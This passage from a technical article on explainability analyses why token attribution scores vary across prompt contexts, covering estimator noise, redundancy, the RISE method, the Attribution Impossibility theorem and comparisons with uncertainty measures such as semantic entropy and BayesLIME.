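Contexts are also rarely independent. Ten paraphrases from the same model may share most of their phrasing and so carry less information than ten unrelated ones. A similar problem affects averages over many texts. Zhang and colleagues resampled their data 10,000 times and reported a 95% interval of 0.574 to 0.607 for one classifier's flip rate on film reviews. The interval is about as wide as 3,600 independent cases would give, but these cases came from 200 reviews with 18 edits each. If some reviews are easier to flip than others, the true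 uncertainty is larger.

More contexts cost more computation. At $n+1$ model runs per explanation, leave-one-out occlusion over $K$ contexts needs a total of

$$K(n+1).$$

Occluding each token of a 200-token prompt in turn, plus one run of the intact prompt per context, takes 2,010 runs for 10 contexts and 10,050 for 50. When the contexts differ only in added passages, the analyst can save runs by occluding only the tokens that all versions share. Gradient times input would need only 50 forward and 50 backward passes for 50 contexts.

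LIME can require far more computation. In 2023 Burger and colleagues used 4,500 samples per explanation for film reviews, because fewer samples gave noticeably different results from one setting to the next. At that rate, explaining a single review in fifty contexts would take 225,000 model runs. Searching for damaging edits takes even more computation. Burger and colleagues left film reviews out of their 2025 study because generating the examples would have taken about 125 days on one graphics processor.

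### Another meaning of "stability"

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, define stability differently, for explanations that select a set of features. They hide the rest of the input and call the explanation stable if the model's prediction stays the same when a few of the hidden features are restored. In one of their examples, LIME selects parts of a photograph that are enough for a classifier to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but adding three more parts changes the prediction to a coral reef.

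Let $\alpha$ be a string of zeros and ones marking the selected features, and let $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ be all the selections that add at most $r$ features to it. An explanation has hard stability at radius $r$ if every selection in $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ gives the same prediction as $\alpha$. Soft stability is the proportion that do:

$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha' \sim \Delta_r(\alpha)}\big[f(x \odot \alpha') \cong f(x \odot \alpha)\big],$$

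where $x \odot \alpha$ is the input with only the selected features visible and $\cong$ means that the predictions agree.

Checking every selection is usually infeasible, so Jin and colleagues draw $N$ of them at random and count how many preserve the prediction. To estimate $\tau_r$ within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, they need

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

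For an error of 0.1 and 90% confidence, 150 samples are enough, regardless of input length. The test for hard stability needs only 22 samples at the same settings, but all of them must preserve the prediction. Passing it supports, with 90% confidence, the claim that at most one addition in ten would change the prediction, but does not prove that none would.

Attribution variance measures how much the scores change while the answer stays the same, whereas soft stability measures how often the prediction changes when more features are added to a fixed selection. A high value of $\tau_r$ therefore does not guarantee that a paraphrase would lead to the same selection. It also does not guarantee that the selected features reproduce the model's original prediction, because the definition compares the prediction for $\alpha'$ with the prediction for $\alpha$, not with the prediction for the full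 input. An explanation that selects every token has perfect stability at any radius because no tokens are left to add.

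## Why attributions change when the context changes

A token's score can differ between two contexts because the explanation method's results vary randomly between runs (estimator noise) or because the context itself affects the score. The variance $V_i$ includes both effects, but an analyst can separate them by running the method several times in each context.

### Separating noise from the effect of context

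Let $C$ be a context drawn at random from the analyst's set, and $S$ the random seed of the explanation method. The law of total variance splits the variance of token $i$'s score into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\phi_i) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C\big[\operatorname{Var}_S(\phi_i \mid C)\big]}_{\text{estimator noise}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_C\big(\mathbb{E}_S[\phi_i \mid C]\big)}_{\text{variance between contexts}}.$$

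The variance of a token's attribution score has two parts. The first is the average variance across repeated runs at a fixed context. The second is the variance of the token's true average score across contexts.

To estimate them, the analyst runs the method $R$ times in each of $K$ contexts. Let $s_W^2$ be the average variance within a context and $s_M^2$ the variance of the $K$ context averages. The averages still contain some noise, which has to come off:

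$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}_{\text{between}} = s_M^2 - \frac{s_W^2}{R}.$$

Suppose there are ten contexts with five runs each, the average variance within a context is 0.010, and the variance of the ten averages is 0.012. Noise contributes 0.010/5 = 0.002 to the variance of the averages, so the variance between contexts is about 0.010. An analyst who ran the method only once per context would have found a variance of about 0.020 and might have concluded that context caused all of it, although half was noise. If noise dominates, the estimate of the variance between contexts can be negative, and analysts then usually treat it as zero.

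One run per context is not enough to separate the two parts. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same law to classifiers of disturbances in electrical power signals, with different trained models in place of different contexts. They ran LIME once per model and acknowledge that this gives only the total variance.

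When the target is a probability or a logit, occlusion, gradient times input and pooled attention return the same score every time they are rerun, so they have no noise term. Repeatable scores can still be inaccurate. Nguyen's integrated gradients scores, for example, would miss their required total by the same amount in every rerun.

A method that gives the same explanation on every rerun can still be unstable across contexts. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) compares LIME with SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. For two of the detectors, SHAP gave the same explanation on every rerun and LIME did not. SHAP's advantage in consistency was smaller when the researchers slightly reworded the documents.

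### How large the noise can be

The amount of noise depends heavily on the input. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on individual posts from online discussion groups. For one post that a classifier had to label as electronics or cryptography, every run chose the same three words: "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". For posts about Christianity or atheism, the chosen words varied between runs.

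Madaan and colleagues found a similar divide in tables of numbers. LIME's noise was close to zero for about 69% of the diabetes records they tested, but for only about 27% of the records in a larger artificial dataset. A noise estimate from one context may therefore be badly wrong for another, so repeating the explanation at least twice in every context is safer than repeating it many times in one.

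Shapley values for text can be very noisy. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) used five random seeds to explain classifications of Yelp reviews and of sentence pairs in which one sentence may or may not follow from the other. The token rankings from different seeds had a low correlation. Raising the correlation above 0.40, which is only moderate agreement, usually took thousands of model evaluations and about 33 seconds per text. With fewer evaluations, explanations of the same text would look unstable even if the context stayed the same.

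In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used repeated runs to measure how much scores differ when only the seed changes, and treated this as the noise floor. The model was a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, and it predicted from census data whether a person earned over $50,000. Patel replaced exact ages with the midpoints of 3, 5 or 10 age bands, drawn in two ways, for a total of six conditions. KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than its noise floor in all six, but LIME's did so in only two. In the other four, a study without repeated runs could have mistaken LIME's noise for an effect.

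The comparison is strict because a real effect could fall below the floor. Patel used the same seeds before and after changing the ages, so part of the noise cancels out of the measured change. The floor comes from comparing different seeds, so it contains all of the noise.

Noise can also come from the language model. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, gave GPT-4.1 mini different subsets of a patient's symptoms, asked for a diagnosis, and measured how close in meaning each answer was to the one based on all the symptoms. The Shapley formula uses the result for each subset several times. If the model writes a different answer each time, the symptoms' scores no longer add up to the total they are supposed to explain.

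Storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it solves this problem, but Naudot and colleagues warn that it can make the model look less random than it is. Anyone who reruns the calculation without deleting the stored answers also won't see the noise. Averaging several answers per subset reduces the noise but requires more queries.

Removing noise makes the scores repeatable but not necessarily faithful. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) proves that as LIME takes more samples, the uncertainty about its weights falls to zero but the error of its linear approximation remains. If the model's behaviour near the input is not linear, LIME's weights will be precise but still misdescribe that behaviour.

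### Four causes of the remaining variance

Once the noise is gone, scores can still differ between contexts for four reasons:

- The new context changes the model's answer.
- The answer stays the same, but the model depends on different tokens.
- The new context adds or removes a token that repeats information found elsewhere, and credit moves between the copies.
- The model behaves in the same way, but the explanation method does not.

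The law of total variance can isolate changed answers too. Let $\mu_i(C)$ be the token's noise-free score in context $C$, and $A$ the model's answer. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}_C(\mu_i) = \mathbb{E}_A\big[\operatorname{Var}(\mu_i \mid A)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_A\big(\mathbb{E}[\mu_i \mid A]\big).$$

The second term is the variance associated with changes in the answer. Keeping only context changes that preserve the answer removes this term, but a lot of variance can remain. In Patel's experiment, the new age bands changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people. Yet depending on the condition, 45% to 94% of people kept the same predicted class while their KernelSHAP score for age changed by more than the 95th percentile of the noise. The overall ranking of features hardly changed, with a median correlation above 0.979.

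Patel also proves that, for KernelSHAP, explaining the model with banded ages is the same as explaining the original model for a person of a different age. The new scores may therefore be correct for the input the model received. Even when the model's answer stays the same, its input or the way it uses that input may have changed.

No formula separates the other three causes, so the analyst has to test for them by editing the prompt. Artefacts of the method often come from the way it represents a missing token. For example, deleting "battery" from "The phone battery died" leaves a grammatical sentence, "The phone died", but deleting it from "The battery died" leaves the ungrammatical "The died". The second score includes the effect of the broken grammar, so the difference between the two scores is a poor measure of how much the model relies on "battery". If the analyst replaces the word with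 a neutral noun instead and the difference disappears, deletion was the cause.

KernelSHAP fills in missing features with values from a background sample of other examples, and the choice of sample affects the result. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, researchers explained a single neural network trained on breast cancer data 20 times, changing only this sample. With 50 examples in the sample, 11% of feature pairs flipped order more than 10% of the time, and this share fell to 4% with 200 examples.

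LIME has a similar hidden setting, the range around the input from which it draws samples. Zhang, Song and colleagues tested it on artificial data where they knew which features mattered at each point. With the default range, LIME often picked features that mattered across the whole dataset instead of those that mattered locally. For one data point, cutting the range to a tenth of the default recovered the three correct features. More samples would not have improved the default result.

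### A token that matters only in some contexts

Two toy models show how variance can be high without any noise or artefact. In the first, the output is the product of a token $x$ and its context $c$:

$$f(x, c) = x \cdot c.$$

Here $x = 1$ if the token is present and 0 if the analyst removes it, while $c$ is 1 in some contexts and 0 in others. The token might be a figure in a document and $c$ an instruction to use that document. The leave-one-out score of $x$ is

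$$f(1, c) - f(0, c) = c,$$

so it is 1 when $c = 1$ and 0 when $c = 0$. If half of the contexts have $c = 1$, the variance is 0.25, the highest possible value for scores between 0 and 1. Yet every explanation is right. The token determines the output in half of the contexts and has no effect in the others.

The output also changes in this example, so an output-preserving filter would not keep both kinds of context. A small extension gets around the filter. Add a second token $y$ that takes over when $c = 0$:

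$$f(x, y, c) = c\,x + (1-c)\,y.$$

When both tokens are present, the output is always 1, but the score of $x$ is still $c$ and the score of $y$ is $1-c$. For example, suppose an email and an invoice both list a price of 40 euros, and the prompt includes an instruction specifying which one to use. The model answers "40 euros" either way. If the model follows the instruction, a faithful explanation has to highlight the email in one case and the invoice in the other.

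This is a problem for claim A, that high variance marks an unfaithful explanation, whenever researchers check only that the answer stayed the same. Switching the instruction from the email to the invoice changes the prompt's meaning, so a test limited to true paraphrases would exclude it. But a paraphrase can also lead a model to rely on different words, a risk noted in the study of detectors of machine-generated text.

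The size of the variance also depends on the method. Naudot and colleagues give the example of two features that are useless alone but produce an output of 1 together. Leave-one-out gives each feature 1, for a total of 2, because removing either one reduces the output to 0. Shapley values give each feature one half. If the analyst scores $c$ as well as $x$ in the product model, the Shapley value of $x$ alternates between 0.5 and 0, and its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.0625 even though the model is no more stable than before.

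### A fact that appears twice

In the second toy model, the answer requires a fact that the prompt may contain more than once. The output is 1 if at least one copy is present and 0 otherwise:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2).$$

When the context contains one copy of the fact, removing it lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the fact scores 1 under both leave-one-out and Shapley. With two copies, removing either one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives each copy 0. The Shapley value averages each copy's contribution over the orders in which the copies can be added. The first copy added raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each copy scores 0.5.

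| Copies of the fact | Leave-one-out score per copy | Shapley value per copy | Effect of removing all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $m > 1$ | 0 | $1/m$ | 1 |

The answer and its dependence on the fact are the same in every row, and only the scores of individual copies change. A user who sees a leave-one-out heat map for the prompt with two copies might wrongly conclude that the model did not use the fact. The model did use it, but either copy was enough to produce the answer.

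In real models, a repeated fact is rarely completely redundant. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.10 without the fact, 0.80 with one copy and 0.85 with two. A single copy scores 0.70. When there are two, leave-one-out gives each 0.05 and the Shapley value gives each 0.375. The scores still fall sharply, even though the probability of the right answer rises slightly.

This situation is common when a system retrieves documents to help a model answer a question. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for the same query are likely to overlap in content. Adding one more document can reduce the scores of all the others. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same effect in teams of AI agents. If every agent has a clone that can do its work,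 leave-one-out gives every agent zero credit, while a reasonable method would give clones equal shares.

The analyst can avoid this problem by removing all copies together and scoring them as a group, as in the last column of the table. The group's score does not change when someone adds another copy. Finding all the copies is difficult, since two passages can state the same fact in different words.

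Removing tokens separately and together also helps distinguish redundancy from a real change in what the model uses. If removing either passage alone has no effect but removing both changes the answer, the passages are redundant. In the example with the email and the invoice, removing only the one named in the instruction would change the answer, at least if the model follows the instruction strictly.

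### RISE, a method designed for redundant prompts

Sengupta and colleagues developed a method called RISE, for Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation, to deal with repeated information. It scores parts of a prompt, such as instructions, retrieved passages and questions, instead of individual tokens. Each part $C_i$ gets credit only for information about the output $T$ that the rest of the prompt, $C_{\setminus i}$, does not already provide. The measure of this is conditional mutual information:

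$$\Delta_i = I(C_i; T \mid C_{\setminus i}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(T \mid C_i, C_{\setminus i})}{p(T \mid C_{\setminus i})}\right], \qquad \mathrm{RISE}_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_j \Delta_j + \varepsilon}.$$

The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The logarithm compares how likely the output is with and without part $i$. The average must run over many prompts, because within one fixed prompt nothing varies and the mutual information is zero. A RISE score therefore depends on a collection of prompts as well as on the prompt being explained.

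Sengupta and colleagues illustrate the aim with a person who asks the way to a café. One passer-by says to turn left, and a second repeats the advice. Sengupta and colleagues argue that the explanation for the left turn should mainly credit the first passer-by and give the second almost nothing. But the formula treats identical pieces of advice the same way, and it gives both zero because each is fully predictable from the other, as they prove for exact duplicates.

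This result conflicts with another of their claims, that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original parts unchanged. An exact copy of a passage is redundant by their definition, yet it lowers the original passage's score to zero. The claim fails here because the copy becomes part of the "rest of the prompt" against which the original is measured.

Suppose a fact contributes 0.8 bits of information and the question 0.2, giving them RISE scores of 0.8 and 0.2. If someone pastes in a second copy of the fact, both copies score 0 and the question scores 1. The question now ranks above the fact, even though the model's answer has not changed. On exact duplicates, RISE behaves like leave-one-out and is less stable than the Shapley value.

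Sengupta and colleagues tested RISE mainly with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions with passages. They duplicated, paraphrased and reordered parts of the prompt and kept only the cases where the output did not change. They compared RISE with attention scores and with perturbation, which removes parts of the prompt and measures the effect. The first three rows below come from a test with 20 examples, the last two from one with 30.

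| Measure | Attention | Perturbation | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank stability (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Overlap of top five parts (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Splitting of credit between duplicates (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Faithfulness gap (higher is better) | −3.15 | 3.79 | 3.79 |
| Splitting between overlapping passages (lower is better) | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

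RISE has the lowest rank stability of the three methods and perturbation has the highest, which contradicts the claim in the abstract that RISE gives "significantly more stable and robust explanations than traditional perturbation-based methods". RISE also has the lowest overlap of the top five parts. It splits credit between duplicates less than perturbation does, but attention splits it even less.

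Sengupta and colleagues argue that lower rank stability is expected, because RISE is designed to move credit away from repeated text, and that high stability can be misleading. The second point is sound, since a stable explanation can still be unfaithful. But it is a reason to judge explanations by something other than stability, and it doesn't support the claim that RISE is more stable. Expecting lower stability also conflicts with the supposed guarantee that redundant text leaves the original scores unchanged.

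The faithfulness gap compares how far the answer's likelihood falls after removing the two highest-scoring parts with how far it falls after removing the two lowest-scoring parts. On this measure, RISE and perturbation have identical results, including the standard deviation of 5.48, and they also match on the last row. If an analyst estimates $p(T \mid C_{\setminus i})$ by running the model without part $i$, then for a single prompt the logarithm in the formula is the leave-one-out score for the log-probability, which may explain the match. RISE therefore seems to have been the same as leave-one-out in this test. The two methods gave very different results in the first test, so the calculation was presumably different there.

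Further results in the appendix give RISE a rank stability of 0.74 for duplication, 0.69 for paraphrasing and 0.72 for reordering, and duplicate splitting of 0.06 to 0.10. These are hard to reconcile with the first test, because no average of them could produce its figures of 0.31 and 0.50. Even if the appendix figures are correct, RISE is still less stable than perturbation, which scores 0.81.

In one example prompt, perturbation gave the question 92% of the credit, while a simplified version of RISE gave it almost none. Sengupta and colleagues regard the 92% as a failure, because removing the question disrupts the output regardless of the evidence. That objection is reasonable if the goal is to find which passage the model used. But the answer does depend on the question, and the passages alone would rarely reveal what the question was, so a score near zero is hard to justify under the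 definition of RISE.

The paper contains a better answer to duplication in its appendix, where the formula is applied to groups:

$$\Delta_g = I(C_g; T \mid C_{\setminus g}).$$

If $g$ contains every copy of a fact, the group keeps its full score no matter how many copies there are. Sengupta and colleagues present this as an optional extension, but it is the version with the property they wanted.

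### Correlated features and the Attribution Impossibility

Redundancy also causes instability when the model changes and the input does not. *The Attribution Impossibility*, by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, contains a theorem about this. It concerns rankings of features by importance and three properties that people might want from them:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's attribution for $j$ is higher.
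- It is stable if it is the same for every model trained in the same way.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair, with no ties.

The theorem has one assumption, which the authors call the Rashomon property. For any two features in a correlated group, there are two models that rank them in opposite orders:

$$\phi_j(f) > \phi_k(f) \quad\text{and}\quad \phi_k(f') > \phi_j(f').$$

No ranking can then have all three properties. A complete ranking must choose an order, say $j$ above $k$. A stable ranking must use the same order for $f'$. But a ranking faithful to $f'$ must put $k$ above $j$. The paper also gives a proof of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

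Correlated features make the assumption realistic. Gradient boosting, for example, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If two features carry nearly the same information, the other has little left to add once the first tree has used one of them. A different random seed can reverse their roles with almost no effect on the predictions.

The order of importance of two measurements is unstable only when they are both highly correlated and similarly important. In breast cancer data, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48% of comparisons between training runs. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 changed order in only 2%, because one measurement was clearly more important.

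With further axioms, the paper also predicts how unequal the credit will be. One axiom is that a feature's attribution is proportional to the number of times the trees use it, and another fixes how often they use the favoured feature. Under these axioms, the favoured feature gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as much credit as the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation. For $\rho = 0.9$ the predicted ratio is 5.26, but the measured ratio of uses was 1.99 in an experiment with the simplest possible trees. The exact formula is therefore much less certain than the theorem, which does not depend on it.

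Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads recommend giving up completeness. Averaging attributions over many trained models brings interchangeable features closer to a tie, and the analyst can report them as tied. For the pair with a correlation of 0.98, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate from 45% to 30%. Averaging helps people who want to know what models of this kind tend to learn, but it is less useful for explaining one deployed model, which may depend on one of the two features more than the other.

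The evidence for tokens comes from DistilBERT, a small model that reads a whole text at once. Researchers trained it on film reviews with five random seeds, measured how much attention each token received in ten test sentences, and compared neighbouring tokens. For 14.5% of neighbouring pairs, the order flipped in more than 10% of comparisons. The average correlation between whole rankings was 0.956, so most of each ranking stayed the same. Tripling the length of training did not change the 14.5% figure.

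With five models, the threshold of 10% is easy to cross. Five models form ten pairs, so if one model disagrees with the other four about two tokens, four of the ten comparisons are flips. This would explain why "not" and "bad" have a flip rate of 40%. Adding random noise to the attention weights of the original model instead made 88% of pairs unstable, but noise of that size changes the weights far more than ordinary training does.

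The authors describe the token results as "preliminary evidence" rather than an extension of the theorem, since attention weights do not satisfy the axioms behind their numerical predictions. The test also varied the model while keeping every sentence fixed, so the 14.5% does not estimate how often token rankings change when the context changes. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) has the same limitation because it compared 100 equivalent versions of CamemBERT, a French language model, on news texts. In the two short texts it examined closely, every token was relevant in at least some of the explanations.

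How much explanations vary between training runs can depend on the context. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) compared ten-word sentences with shuffled copies of the same sentences. For all but one of the 80 pairs, the variation between training runs differed significantly between the ordered and shuffled versions. Someone who explains a single deployed model never sees this variation, but it can affect whether another team that trains its own copy of the model gets the same explanation.

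The theorem's logic does carry over to contexts. Suppose a fixed model depends more on token $j$ in one context and more on token $k$ in another. Then no single ranking without ties can be faithful in both contexts. But here the model's dependence really differs between contexts, as in the example with the email and the invoice, so the rankings should differ too. An explanation that stayed the same would be wrong in at least one of the contexts.

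## How attribution variance relates to other uncertainty estimates

Researchers call many different quantities "uncertainty", and the usual division into epistemic and aleatoric does little to distinguish them. For example, Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, add random noise to a model's input and treat the effect as aleatoric, but Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, add similar noise to text to simulate epistemic uncertainty. It is more useful to compare estimates by what they vary, hold fixed and record.

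| Estimate | What varies | What stays fixed | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, perplexity | nothing | prompt, model, text so far | next-token probabilities |
| Semantic entropy | the sampled answer | prompt, model | spread of meanings |
| Paraphrase consistency | wording of the prompt | model, with no random sampling | agreement between answers |
| Split of in-context uncertainty | worked examples in the prompt, decoded answers | question, model weights | entropy of answers, in two parts |
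| Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles | the model's active units or its weights | prompt | spread of predictions |
| BayesLIME and BayesSHAP intervals | random samples inside the explanation method | prompt, model | range of each attribution |
| Explanation sets for the best model | the model, among those that fit the data well | training data | range of each attribution |
| Bootstrap distributions | training data and the model fitted to it | list of features | spread of each attribution |
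| Attribution variance across contexts | context | model, explanation target | spread of each attribution |

Paraphrase consistency and the decomposition of in-context uncertainty are the estimates most similar to attribution variance, because they also vary the context. However, they measure how the model's answers change rather than how its attributions change.

### Estimates that leave the context alone

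Token entropy describes one step of generation. Perplexity summarises a whole text of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

Perplexity would be 2 if every token had a probability of 0.5, and about 1.01 if every token had a probability of 0.99. Token probability and perplexity both need only one run of the model, so they are the natural baseline for methods that need more computation.

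Both also react to wording. A model that is certain of the capital of France may still hesitate between "Paris" and "It is Paris". Semantic entropy removes this effect in three steps, which *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) credits to Kuhn, Farquhar and their colleagues: sample several answers, group them by meaning, and compute the entropy over the groups. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, two answers belong together if a second model judges that each implies the other. With $K$ answers in $M$ groups $C_1, \dots, C_M$,

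$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \log p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{|C_k|}{K}.$$

If eight of ten answers give one birthday and two give another, the semantic entropy is 0.50. If all ten birthdays differ, it is 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a variant that weights each answer by its probability instead of counting answers.

Semantic entropy is zero when a model repeats the same false birthday ten times. It is also zero when a model always answers "yes" to one phrasing of a question and "no" to another, if the analyst samples from only one phrasing.

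Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles keep the prompt fixed and vary the model. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units on each run, and an ensemble uses several separately trained models. The analyst averages the predictions and takes the entropy of the average. This entropy is high when the predictions differ, but also when every prediction spreads its probability over the same several outputs.

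### Measures that change the context but follow the answer

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, rephrase a prompt $k$ times and have the model pick its most probable token at every step, which removes sampling noise. If $a_i$ is the answer to paraphrase $i$, paraphrase consistency is the share of answers that match the most common one:

$$\mathrm{PC@}k = \frac{\max_a |\{i : a_i = a\}|}{k}.$$

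The lowest possible value is $1/k$. Flouro and Chadwick report that the outputs of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, agreed with each other only 23.8% of the time. They then removed about a third of the model's parameters in stages, training the rest to imitate a larger model, and agreement rose to 55.9%.

Flouro and Chadwick's further tests do not reproduce this gain. They gave both versions of the model 50 arithmetic prompts and 50 factual ones, with ten paraphrases of each. Agreement rose only from 29.6% to 31.6% on arithmetic and fell from 44.0% to 23.2% on facts. They also mention that the original model's arithmetic answers differed in format, so some of the measured disagreement may be unrelated to what the model computed. Grouping answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, would help with this problem.

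A consistent answer can be wrong. When asked in ten ways for the largest planet, the original model gave varied answers, including Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn. The compressed model answered six times that the largest planet is the sun.

Attributions can vary across contexts even when paraphrase consistency is perfect. If an analyst keeps only the changes that preserve the model's output, paraphrase consistency is 1 by construction, and any remaining attribution variance comes from something the answers do not show. For example, when an email and an invoice both list a price of 40 euros, the model may take the price from the email in some contexts and from the invoice in others, while giving the same answer.

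Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, change the demonstrations, the worked examples that a prompt provides to show the model its task. They ask for the emotion in a sentence, for instance, and repeat the question with $L$ different sets of demonstrations. Let $p_j$ be the distribution over the possible labels with set $j$, built from several decoded answers, and $\bar p$ the average distribution. The total entropy then splits in two:

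$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} H(p_j)}_{\text{from the demonstrations}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} H(p_j)}_{\text{from the model}}.$$

Suppose a model is given two different sets of demonstrations. If it assigns probability 1 to "joy" with one set and probability 1 to "love" with the other, the total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, and all of it comes from the demonstrations. If it assigns probability 0.5 to each label with both sets, the total is the same, but all of it comes from the model.

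Ling and colleagues call the part from the demonstrations aleatoric and the part from the model epistemic. The first term is doubtful because the same formula is standard for ensembles, with versions of a model in place of sets of demonstrations, and there the disagreement term counts as epistemic. The second is doubtful when a question has several right answers, like the earlier request for a prime below ten. This second problem matters less for the classification tasks that Ling and colleagues study, where one label is supposed to be right.

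The formula splits uncertainty about answers into components, as the law of total variance splits the variance of attributions. An analyst could report both splits from the same set of runs.

### Attributions of uncertainty

Finding which parts of an input make a model's answer uncertain is easy to confuse with measuring how uncertain an attribution is. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) presents a method for the first task, applied to phrases in a question. In one example, the question is whether a man in a suit walked into "the bank" to make a deposit. The man might be a customer or a robber, and the bank might be beside a river. The method generates clarifications for each ambiguous phrase, measures how much each one lowers the entropy of the answers, and uses Shapley values to divide the total reduction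 among the phrases.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) also offers a gradient-based score for how much each token influences the model's uncertainty. In both cases the explanation target $f$ is itself a measure of uncertainty, and $\phi_i$ is token $i$'s share of it. Attribution variance is $\operatorname{Var}(\phi_i)$ across contexts, for any target. If a phrase makes an answer very uncertain by the same amount in every context, its attribution variance is zero.

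Shilpika and colleagues report attribution and uncertainty separately. They define a prompt token's attribution as the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the response given the full prompt divided by its probability with that token averaged out. They also report the token's entropy given the rest of the prompt, which measures how replaceable the token is in its position and does not depend on the response.

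### Intervals on attributions

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, from *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, give each attribution a credible interval, a range that should contain the score with a stated probability. In an example from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, 100 random samples around a case gave overlapping intervals for several features, so it was unclear which mattered most. With 2,000 samples, the intervals were narrower and "female" was clearly the most important feature.

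The method also estimates how many more samples an analyst needs. If $S$ samples have left a squared error of $s^2$ in the linear fit, $\bar\pi$ is their average weight and $W$ is the desired distance from the score to either end of a 95% interval, the number is

$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2} - S.$$

For $s^2 = 0.05$ and $\bar\pi = 0.5$, a distance of 0.1 takes about 154 samples in total and a distance of 0.05 takes about 615.

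The intervals cover only estimator noise. Token B in the earlier example could have an interval of ±0.01 in every context even though its attribution moves from 0.10 to 0.70 between contexts. BayesLIME also reports the error of its linear approximation, which is arguably the better warning of an unfaithful explanation.

Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, want the explanation of a model nobody has, the best one that unlimited data could produce. One of their methods collects every model whose average loss $L_n$ on $n$ training examples is close to the minimum, and reports the range of their explanations:

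$$C = \Big\{\phi(f) : L_n(f) \le \min_{f'} L_n(f') + 2\varepsilon_n\Big\}.$$

$\varepsilon_n$ is an upper bound on the gap between the training loss and the true loss. The set $C$ contains the best model's explanation with a chosen probability. Two other methods start from a prior distribution over models and usually give narrower intervals. For a picture of a handwritten 2, the intervals narrowed as the number of training images rose from 10 to 100 to 1,000.

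Marx and colleagues distinguish scientists, who use a model to learn about the world, from auditors, who want to know what one model does. The paper's intervals are for scientists. Explanations of other models that the same data might have produced are of little help to an auditor of a single deployed language model.

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, resample the training data many times, refit the model each time and recompute the SHAP values. They noticed that many values are exactly zero, so they model each one as a mixture. With probability $w$ the value is zero, and otherwise it comes from a distribution $G$:

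$$T \sim w\,\delta_0 + (1-w)\,G.$$

To rank features, they add up the absolute values over all the data and combine three properties of the total: how often it is zero ($P_0$), its median when it is not ($m$), and its standard deviation ($s$):

$$\mathrm{RoSHAP} = (1-P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}.$$

Xiang and colleagues ran a simulation with 1,000 features, only ten of which carried signal. Using 1,000 refits placed eight of the ten among the top 12. A single SHAP run placed five there, according to their table of ranks, and gave the strongest feature a score of zero. Ten refits did almost as well as 1,000 near the top of the ranking. Xiang and colleagues explain this with a proof that the total is approximately normal when it is the sum of many small terms. The proof does not justify using fewer refits for one token in one prompt, because there are no terms to sum.

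Xiang and colleagues tested RoSHAP on tables and images and did not vary any context. But their mixture suits tokens that matter only in some contexts. If $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of $G$, the variance of the mixture is

$$\operatorname{Var}(T) = (1-w)\,\sigma^2 + w(1-w)\,\mu^2.$$

The second term is the variance that comes from the token switching on and off. In the earlier product model, where a token scores 1 in half the contexts and 0 in the rest, $\sigma^2$ is zero, so the second term makes up the whole variance of 0.25. An auditor would learn much more from a separate report of $w$ than from the variance alone.

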